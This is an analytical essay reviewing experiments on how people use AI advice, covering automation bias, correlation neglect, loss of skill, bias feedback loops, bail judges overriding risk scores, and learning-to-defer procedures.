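|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

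Across the groups with no money at stake, people working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. So on at least 18 of every 100 questions, the advice turned what would have been a right answer into a wrong answer or no answer. Because people were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence of automation bias. The advice also made people more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence without money at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI.

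When someone says "I don't know", colleagues learn that a second opinion is needed. In these experiments, people with AI almost stopped saying it, even though they were wrong more often. Having money at stake helped a little. People with money at stake asked for advice less often in experiments 2 and 3, and payments increased the share of right answers among people with AI in all three experiments that used them. But people with AI still lost money. In experiment 3, they lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without it.

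Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know the tool was unreliable, and nothing in the experiment indicated that it was. Those who had usually received good answers from AI had some reason to expect more of them. The results show that people did not detect this AI's mistakes, but they do not show that consulting it was foolish.

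The choice of questions also makes it impossible to estimate everyday harm from this study. Marcoccia and colleagues picked minor visual details because people rarely write about them online, so a model trained mostly on online text would probably invent an answer. This works well for studying how people respond to bad advice, but it leaves out the benefit of good advice. Suppose that right advice would have raised accuracy from 27.5% to 90%, an invented figure. An AI that gave right advice on 23% of such questions would then have done no harm on average, and a better one would have helped. The newer models that the researchers tried were often right even on these six questions, although all of them failed on the hardest.

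In an interview with IBM Think, Capraro described the participants' behaviour as "outsourcing the judgment altogether". He contrasted it with earlier research in which people moved only part of the way towards a human adviser's opinion. But none of the five experiments included a human adviser or a search engine, so they can't show whether people trust AI more than another source on the same questions. The questions were obscure, and people may defer more when they know very little.

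### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misread advice that agrees with them. Correlation neglect, or counting shared evidence twice, makes them too confident. Suppose half of all scans show a tumour, and the radiologist's reading is right 70% of the time. If the radiologist sees a tumour, the odds that there is one are 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. If the program is also right 70% of the time, its errors are independent, and it also reports a tumour, the odds multiply:

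2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44

5.44 ÷ (5.44 + 1) = 84%

But if the program and the radiologist are both responding to the same shadow, the program's result adds no evidence, and the chance of a tumour is still 70%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will put the chance at 84%. In a hospital that operates without further tests once the chance is above 80%, that mistake would send the patient to surgery.

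Double-counting can also change a yes-or-no answer. If the radiologist has three independent clues, each right 70% of the time, and goes with the majority, the answer is right 78% of the time. Suppose the program's output repeats one of those clues and the radiologist counts it as a fourth. When that clue conflicts with the other two, the 2–1 majority becomes a 2–2 tie and the radiologist has to guess, so accuracy falls to 74%. If the radiologist also distrusts the program and gives its output only half a vote, the other two clues win by 2 to 1.5, so the second mistake cancels out the first and accuracy returns to 78%.

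Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turn this reasoning into a general model. It was developed mostly at MIT and builds on *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. They express evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying. A person who completely neglects the overlap decides by the sign of this sum:

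score = own log-odds + trust × AI's log-odds

Trust is 1 for someone who gives the AI's evidence its full weight and lower for someone who discounts it. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Kong and colleagues prove that AI advice makes this person less accurate than they would be alone when both of these conditions hold:

overlap > 1 − trust ÷ 2

AI's evidence < person's evidence × (trust + 2 × overlap − 2) ÷ trust

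Here "evidence" means the total amount of information each has, so a more accurate judge has more of it. Discounting the AI helps in this model too, because with lower trust the advice does harm only at higher levels of overlap. Discounting removed the harm completely with the three clues, but it does not always do so here because the clues vary in strength.

The formulas also show when a person using the AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. The table lists their results for a person who is right 70% of the time without the AI and gives the AI full weight.

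| Overlap | AI accuracy at which the combination does best |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 75% |
| 70% | 63% to 72% |
| 90% | 68% to 71% |
| 100% | None |

The ranges narrow as the overlap grows. The person does best alone below these ranges, and the AI does best alone above them. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about the research, claims that the team does worse than either the person or the AI would alone when there is a lot of neglect and overlap. The theorem doesn't support this, because even a person who neglects the overlap completely does at least as well with the AI as the weaker of the two would alone.

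Kong and colleagues then looked for these mistakes in ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first answered alone, then saw advice from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The usable data were 2,199 answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with advice. Workers using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Those using Llama were right 79.5% of the time and Llama alone 78.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

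These workers trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence about 29% of the optimal weight under the model. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time, but a rule based on their confidence and GPT-4o's accuracy would have followed it in 92% of those cases. Kong and colleagues calculate that using the rule would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, perhaps because they could read Llama's reasoning and recognise some of its mistakes.

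The data also rule out complete correlation neglect, though Kong and colleagues could not measure partial neglect precisely. They found little correlation to neglect, estimating an overlap of 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the workers' level of trust, advice can make a person worse only if the overlap exceeds about 86%. So ChatBench doesn't test the model's main warning, though it is useful evidence about undertrust.

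ChatBench workers gave the AI too little weight, while people who answered the film questions gave it too much. The experiments differed in many ways, but one likely reason is how much people knew. ChatBench workers had already committed to an answer and were right 61% of the time, whereas most people had to guess on the film questions. People who rely on AI mainly when they feel ignorant, rather than when it is likely to be right, will follow it too rarely on questions they think they understand and too often on obscure ones. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

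### Radiologists who gave the program too little weight

Chest X-rays offer a better test of correlation neglect because the radiologist and the AI examine the same image. In the CheXpert experiment that Autor and Manyika discuss, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied the information that 180 radiologists had when assessing a set of 324 cases. The radiologists saw the image alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. They estimated the probability of each disease, and the researchers compared these estimates with the judgement of an expert panel.

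The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimate with the estimate that best combined the radiologist's own reading with the AI's. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement and treated it as if it were independent of what they had already seen in the image.

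In Kong and colleagues' terms, this is low trust together with correlation neglect. The two can partly offset each other, as they did when the radiologist gave the program half a vote. But a radiologist who discounts every prediction also discounts the ones that add new information, such as a faint shadow they had overlooked. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

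Because the researchers controlled which information the radiologists saw, the experiment gives good evidence about how the predictions affected accuracy. The explanation for the effect is less certain, because nobody can observe how much weight a radiologist gives to a prediction. Agarwal and colleagues had to infer it from a statistical model, and if the radiologists combined the evidence in a way the model doesn't allow for, their true mistakes may differ from the ones inferred. The radiologists were also assessing old cases for research, and they might use the predictions differently with their own patients or after months of practice with the tool.

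### Losing skill

Using the tool can also leave people less able to work without it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about operators of industrial plants and aircraft. She pointed out that designers automate a task because they think human operators are unreliable, but leave the operators to do whatever the designers could not automate. That mostly means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

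People are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails, because their attention soon drifts. They are also badly prepared to take over, because skills fade without practice. Machines tend to fail in unusual situations, so operators then need more skill than the ordinary job requires. The crew of Air France Flight 447 faced this problem. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it manually, and that their successors would not have that experience.

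Bainbridge relied on earlier research into attention and skill, and did not test experimentally whether automation reduced operators' skill. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* comes closer to such a test. They studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopy, which highlights possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in examinations done without AI.

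Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before their centres introduced an AI system, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the patients in the two periods were alike, doctors working without AI missed adenomas in about 6 more patients per 100 after the system was introduced than before.

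It is much less certain that using AI caused the fall. After the system arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI, but the study did not compare these centres with similar ones without AI over the same six months. Anything else that changed could have contributed. For example, the doctors became busier, doing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. They found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before the system arrived. Since AI systems of this kind usually help doctors find more adenomas, this suggests that the later patients may have had fewer of them.

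The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors. Loss of skill is still a plausible explanation, although three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose much of it. Doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without AI because they had got used to the system's prompts. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it.

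In a four-week MIT study reported by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, 67 participants judged which news headlines with images were genuine. They judged some alone and others with an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could search Google and point out suspicious details, such as a police badge in a photograph. With the assistant, they were 21% more likely to be right. But by the fourth week, their performance on new items without it had fallen by 15.3% from its initial level. About a quarter of the participants believed they were getting better when they were getting worse.

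The 21% is good evidence that the assistant helped at the time, since the same people judged items both with and without it. The evidence that it reduced their skill is weaker. Everyone used the assistant, so the study can't show how performance would have changed after four weeks without one. People may become careless when they repeat a task, even without AI. The researchers also cautioned that four weeks is too short to show what years of AI use would do.

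By contrast, the Go professionals in Shin and colleagues' study seem to have improved after superhuman programs appeared, though that study is no better at establishing a cause. Go players study with a program but have to compete without it, so they keep practising the skill that the program could replace. A doctor who uses AI in every examination gets no such practice. Bainbridge's warning about successors may matter more for students than for the experienced doctors in Poland, because someone who trains with AI from the start may never acquire the skill.

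## What human overrides and biases cost

People label the examples an AI learns from, tell it what to produce and decide whether to use its answer. Their bias and noise can do harm at each of these points. Researchers have measured some of that harm in laboratory tasks, on an investment platform and in bail courts.

### Learning from biased judgements

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) began with a task on which people are slightly biased. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. They were right 63% of the time, so their answers were very noisy as well as slightly biased.

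The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. The network classified 65% of them as more sad, increasing the bias from 3 percentage points to 15. To find out why, they trained the same network on other sets of labels.

| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
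| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with a few switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53% of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

In the last row, the labels had nothing to do with the faces. As with the identical scans in Recht's argument, the most accurate strategy was always to give the more common answer, here "more sad". The same happens to a lesser degree with the participants' answers, because the network gives the more common label when the faces provide little information. Noise that would cancel out in an average can therefore make a small human bias much larger in an AI.

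This network was correct about 66% of the time, so anyone who checked only its accuracy would have found it no worse than the people it learned from.

Fifty new participants, who showed no overall bias on their own, then worked with the network. For each of 300 groups of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the network's became steadily more biased. They chose "more sad" 51% of the time in the first 50 groups and 61% of the time in the last 50.

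For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people who had studied the original participants' answers. These people chose "more sad" 55% of the time, and participants who saw those choices did not become measurably more biased. In two other versions, the researchers misled participants about whose answers they were seeing.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
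|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points |

Participants deferred more often when they believed they were dealing with an AI, but that belief only partly explains why they picked up the network's bias. Those who thought its answers came from a person still picked up some of the bias, so a person with an equally strong bias might well have passed it on too. The all-human version did less harm partly because there was less bias to pass on.

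In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. They worked in turn with three programs: one that was always right, one that overestimated by 25 points on average, and one that made errors of the same size in both directions. The biased program raised participants' average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The program that erred in both directions had no detectable effect on their bias or accuracy. The accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so people can learn good judgement from a program just as they can learn bad judgement. The biased program influenced participants as much as the accurate one did, but they underestimated its influence.

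Glickman and Sharot also used a real image generator, Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

These experiments are good evidence for each step of the loop, but only over a short period. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the judgements of the people whose bias had grown, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would keep growing. They also don't show how long the effect lasts.

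Much of the damage came from the labels. The network trained on correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. A hospital could similarly train its program on biopsy results instead of radiologists' readings. But biopsy results exist only for patients doctors chose to test, so doctors' judgement would still determine which cases the program learned from.

### Investors who steer the AI

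Users can also pass on their biases through what they ask for. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* summarises a May 2026 study by Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman. They obtained records from an investment adviser whose customers build portfolios by chatting with an AI based on ChatGPT models. In 3,141 conversations between February and June 2024, the AI recommended 4,535 portfolios. Customers invested in only about a tenth of these, and the researchers could also track how the rejected ones performed.

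They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which compares a portfolio's reward with its risk:

Sharpe ratio = (portfolio's return − return on a safe investment) ÷ volatility of the portfolio's return

A portfolio that earns 8 percentage points more than a safe investment, with a volatility of 16 points, has a ratio of 0.5. If its volatility rises to 20 points while it still earns 8 points more, the ratio falls to 0.4.

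Over two quarters, each extra message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower Sharpe ratio, and mentioning an investment by its ticker symbol was associated with a 9.5% lower ratio. When a conversation produced several portfolios, the last did worse than the first because it was riskier, although its returns were no lower. Investors steered the AI towards shares that had recently risen, and the more they intervened, the fewer different shares they held.

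Investors' final choices made things worse, as the portfolios they bought had lower Sharpe ratios than the ones they ignored, again because of higher risk. The odds of investing were 43% higher when the AI's tone was positive instead of neutral, and 62% higher when the conversation ended during market hours, though neither indicates a better portfolio. Financially sophisticated investors did no worse when they mentioned a ticker, but their extra messages and final choices did about as much harm as other investors' did.

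The data are observational, so we can't tell from them whether the messages caused the extra risk. Investors who write more may want riskier portfolios anyway. Comparing the first and last portfolios in one conversation removes differences between investors, but an investor may have kept writing because the first proposal was too cautious. A risky portfolio also matters less to someone who keeps most of their savings elsewhere. Six months is too short to tell whether the extra risk would eventually have earned a higher return.

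The loss of diversification is harder to defend, because an investor can usually take more risk without relying on so few companies. The average portfolio held only about 17 investments. The study had no portfolios made without human input, since even the first one in a conversation responded to a customer's request. The results therefore show that portfolios tended to be worse when customers steered the AI more, but not how well the AI would have invested on its own.

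### Outcomes that nobody sees

Overrides are the third way human error can enter, and some of the best evidence comes from bail decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. The main concern is misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions with a machine-learning algorithm's predictions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) summarises this work as showing that such algorithms can do substantially better than a judge working alone.

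Comparing a judge's decisions with an algorithm's is difficult because the records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them commit misconduct. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, 9 of whom committed misconduct. Nobody knows how many of the algorithm's other 10 would have done so, because the judge kept them in jail. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 9 to 19, so it could be better or worse than the judge's 12.

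We can't safely assume that the 10 detained defendants would have behaved like released people with similar records, because the judge may have detained them for something the records leave out, such as a threat to a witness. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it can make an algorithm look better than it is. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98% between the best and worst assumptions about detained defendants.

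The researchers narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which in effect assigned defendants to judges at random within each shift. Judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. When a judge released nearly everyone with a low risk score, the researchers could observe how nearly all such defendants behaved. They extended the trend across judges to estimate how much misconduct would occur if the court released everyone below a given score.

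### Judges who overrule the risk score

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. Each judge saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and could ignore both. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the misconduct rate among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, which amounts to about 300 extra offences a year. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

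The study also suggests that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. Among people the judges released, the misconduct rate was 15.9%, while the estimated rate if they had released everyone was 14.7%. If both figures are right, the detained defendants would have had a rate of about 9%, so the judges detained safer people than they released. This result is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm because the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so the detained defendants may have been just as risky as the released ones.

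The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. To see what set good judges apart, the researchers divided all 62 into a weaker group, who very probably did worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group with the rest. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm for the weaker group and 1.5 points lower for the stronger group. Sorting judges by their results exaggerates the gap, since some were just lucky or unlucky. But luck doesn't explain all of it, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for statistical noise).

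The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. Angelova and colleagues then built a model of each group that used the information available to the algorithm to predict whom its judges would release. The two models performed almost equally well. The stronger judges did better than their model, which suggests that they were using relevant facts the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else they took into account made their decisions less accurate. This begins to separate knowledge of a special fact from poor weighing of ordinary ones, the two sources of disagreement that Grove and Meehl described.

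Some of the weaker judges' mistakes were visible in the data. They were more reluctant than the stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither predicts misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whom court staff had flagged as a threat, which does predict misconduct. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

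The reasons for the stronger judges' success are less clear. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. But the extra facts the researchers coded from the case reports explained almost none of the stronger judges' advantage. Years of experience didn't predict who would do well either. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers less likely to be in the stronger group.

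The average therefore hides a small benefit from the stronger judges' overrides. Given the two groups' results, these judges must have handled roughly a fifth of the cases. If no other judges had overridden the algorithm, misconduct would have been about 0.3 points lower than under the algorithm alone, instead of 2.4 points higher. The 0.3 figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers identified the stronger judges by their results.

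### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, either release an arrestee on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or require a cash deposit. For a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score built from age and criminal history. The analysis covers 1,891 cases.

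There are two possible errors, giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct and requiring cash from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody observes the second, but random assignment makes it possible to compare the two halves anyway:

unnecessary cash bail = everyone who would have behaved − those who got a signature bond and behaved

The cases were divided at random, so about the same number of people in each half would have behaved. That number cancels out when one half's errors are subtracted from the other's, and the difference depends only on people who got a signature bond.

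Judges agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 76% when they had, but their error rate did not change significantly. The best rule the researchers found for choosing which cases to show it in lowered the error rate by only about 1 percentage point. Similarly, the review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

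The algorithm never decided cases on its own in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its error rate. But following every recommendation would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts as the risk score. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate their method.

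The algorithm performed better than most judges in one study and worse in the other, but the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested whether the algorithm or the judges were better at identifying the riskier defendants. In Wisconsin, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges working alone required it in 25%, so that comparison also depends on how many people the court should release, which is partly a question of values.

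### When people and algorithms want different things

Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct and still reach different decisions. If detention would prevent the misconduct, a judge who weighs only the two harms should detain when:

chance of misconduct > harm of detention ÷ harm of misconduct

A judge who thinks misconduct is four times as harmful as detention will detain people whose risk of misconduct is above 25%. A judge who thinks it is ten times as harmful will detain anyone above 10%. The two will disagree about a defendant whose risk is between 10% and 25% even if neither has misjudged the risk, and a more accurate prediction would not settle the disagreement. If an algorithm's designers chose one threshold and the judge prefers another, the judge will regularly override the algorithm even if both predict equally well.

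In the Wisconsin trial, about 5% of the arrestees went on to commit a violent crime. An algorithm that ranked 100 such arrestees perfectly and recommended cash bail for the riskiest 36 would include all 5 who would commit a violent crime, but also 31 who wouldn't. A judge who required cash from 25 people, none of whom would commit a violent crime, would make those 25 errors and miss the 5 violent people. A simple count would therefore give the judge 30 errors and the algorithm 31, even though the algorithm ranked everyone correctly. The trial is therefore good evidence that the recommendations were harsh, but weak evidence that the scores predicted badly.

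Ben-Michael and colleagues dealt with this by varying the weight given to each error. When violent crime was the outcome, the judge was preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was weighted at least 0.35 times as heavily as a missed offender. Below that, it was unclear from the data which was better, and many people would choose a weight in that range. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a newer randomised trial of the same instrument in Utah, also reports its findings under several sets of values.

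A fixed release rate removes disagreements about how many people to release, but not about which harms matter most. For example, the weaker judges in the eastern city might have accepted more missed court dates to prevent more violence. Angelova and colleagues tested this by weighting each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The law there also limits bail judges to considering the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges can legitimately pursue several aims, so an algorithm that predicts only reoffending is a much poorer standard for judging their overrides.

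Judges may also respond to how a decision could affect them personally. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges, perhaps because a judge can expect less blame for a release that followed the algorithm's recommendation.

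Elections seem to create a similar pressure in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. They overrode fewer recommendations in that period, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

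## Procedures for deciding when human judgement counts

The bail judges were equally free to overrule the algorithm, but when they did, the stronger judges improved on it and the weaker ones did harm. A court could look for better judges or change the procedure. Procedures differ in what the person sees, when the person has to answer, and whose answer prevails. The table compares four procedures.

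| Procedure | What the person sees | When the person judges | Whose answer prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Only the cases that a rule sends them | After the AI has assessed the case | The person's on those cases, the AI's on the rest |
| Judging first | Every case, then the AI's answer | Before seeing the AI's answer, and again afterwards | The person's second answer |
| Extra readers for high AI scores | Every scan, with the AI's marks on it | After the AI | The radiologists' |
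| Challenge on request | The event, but not the machine's ruling | Before the machine rules | The official's, or the machine's if somebody challenges |

### Sending some cases to a person

Under deferral, a sensible rule sends a case to a person when:

person's chance of being right − AI's chance of being right > cost of asking

The cost of asking is expressed as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. If a radiologist's reading costs a twentieth as much as a mistake, the cost of asking is 0.05. A scan that the AI has an 80% chance of reading correctly should then go to the radiologist only if she has more than an 85% chance of reading it correctly.

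The rule comes from comparing the average penalties for deferring to the expert and for letting the AI decide. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the penalty for deferring at β for consulting the expert, plus α if the expert is wrong. If α is 1, the average penalty is β + (1 − expert's chance of being right) for deferring and 1 − AI's chance of being right for letting the AI decide. Deferring has the lower average penalty exactly when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than β.

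Suppose a hospital's AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. It flags 100 cases as doubtful and is right on only 50 of those, so it is right on 850 of the other 900. If people decide the flagged cases instead and get 70 right, the total rises to 920, or 92%. If they get only 45 right, it falls to 895, or 89.5%, and the hospital would have done better to leave every case to the AI. The flags identify the AI's weak spots equally well in both versions, and only people's accuracy on the flagged cases differs.

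People who get 70 of the 100 flagged cases right add 20 correct decisions, since the AI alone gets 50 right. That is worth paying for if a reading costs less than a fifth as much as a mistake. If their errors are independent of the AI's, they correct 35 of its 50 mistakes and change 15 of its 50 right answers to wrong ones. The AI's other 50 mistakes are among the cases it didn't flag, which nobody reads, so even perfect readers could only raise overall accuracy to 95%.

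Xu and colleagues found that cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too, so the hospital can't tell from a radiologist's overall accuracy whether to expect 70 or 45. It has to test its radiologists on the kind of case the AI would flag.

The simplest system passes the cases the AI is least sure about to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras and colleagues, 2017) calls this rejection learning and compares it with learning to defer, which also takes account of who will receive the case. Suppose an AI is equally unsure about blurred scans and scans of patients with implants, and the radiologist reads implants well but does no better than the AI on blurred images. Rejection learning passes on both kinds, while a system that has learned to defer passes on only the implants. In tests with simulated decision-makers, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning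 at the same rate of deferral, and its best versions beat both the decision-maker and the AI working alone. Real people are less regular than simulated ones, so their strengths would probably be harder to learn.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to learn such a rule from a sample of the person's past decisions. The method treats "ask the person" as one more possible answer:

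1. For each case, the AI divides a total score of 1 between the possible answers and "ask the person".
2. During training, it pays a penalty of −log(score of the right answer). If the person got that case right, it also pays −log(score of "ask the person"), which pushes that score up.
3. On a new case, it chooses the option with the highest score.

Suppose 100 scans look the same to the AI, but 70 show a tumour and 30 don't, and the radiologist reads 80 of them correctly. Training pushes up the score for "tumour" 70 times, for "healthy" 30 times and for "ask" 80 times. The total penalty is lowest when the scores are proportional to those counts, at 39%, 17% and 44%. Because "ask" scores highest, the AI asks the radiologist, who is right on 80 scans, whereas the AI's own best answer would be right on 70. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the method finds the best rule for when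 asking carries no penalty.

The training records have to include the person's answers on every kind of case, including those the AI will later decide alone. Once the rule is in use, radiologists see only the deferred scans, so the hospital stops learning how well they read the others. It could keep measuring this by sending them a small random sample of the other scans. Staff also change, and a rule fitted to one radiologist may work poorly for another. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses this problem, while *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) combines deferral with advice to the expert who receives the case.

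### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital that wants a doctor's opinion on every case, uninfluenced by the AI, can make the doctor record an answer before the AI's appears. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which covers techniques that make people think a case through when they might otherwise leave it to the AI. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it, while one who has already reached a view should be able to treat the AI's answer as further evidence.

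Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether this helps doctors notice that an AI has started to fail. They randomly divided 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, into two groups of 24. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. One group saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their mind.

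The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had written its answers themselves. The answers were right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, the doctors did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than the judging-first group's initial answers. Doctors were giving up right answers after the AI contradicted them. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because the initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the trial went on.

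Judging first did not prevent this. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, doctors who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The pattern of differences across the four blocks was statistically significant (p = 0.037). For the last block alone, however, the 95% interval for the effect of judging first, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from 27 percentage points worse to 2 points better. Judging first is therefore unlikely to have helped much in that block, but the trial is only weak evidence that it did harm.

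On any single recording, the doctors had some reason to defer to an AI they had been told was 96% accurate, but how often they disagreed with it was a warning sign. A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone and an AI that is right 96% of the time, with independent errors, will disagree on only about 22% of recordings, or roughly two in each block of ten. In the last block, a doctor who was right on eight of the ten recordings would have disagreed with the AI eight times. With a working AI, that many disagreements would occur less than once in 5,000 blocks.

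Only three doctors in each group mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted, and only 18 of the 48 reported it when asked directly about changes in the system. The doctors' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led the doctors to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Software could have counted the disagreements that the doctors overlooked, but only in the group that judged first, because only those doctors had recorded an independent answer. I think this is the best argument for having doctors judge first, given this result. A hospital could compare all its doctors' first answers with the AI's and investigate when the rate of disagreement jumps. Schlicker and colleagues also want hospitals and developers to monitor AI systems, since an individual doctor under time pressure would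 struggle to do it.

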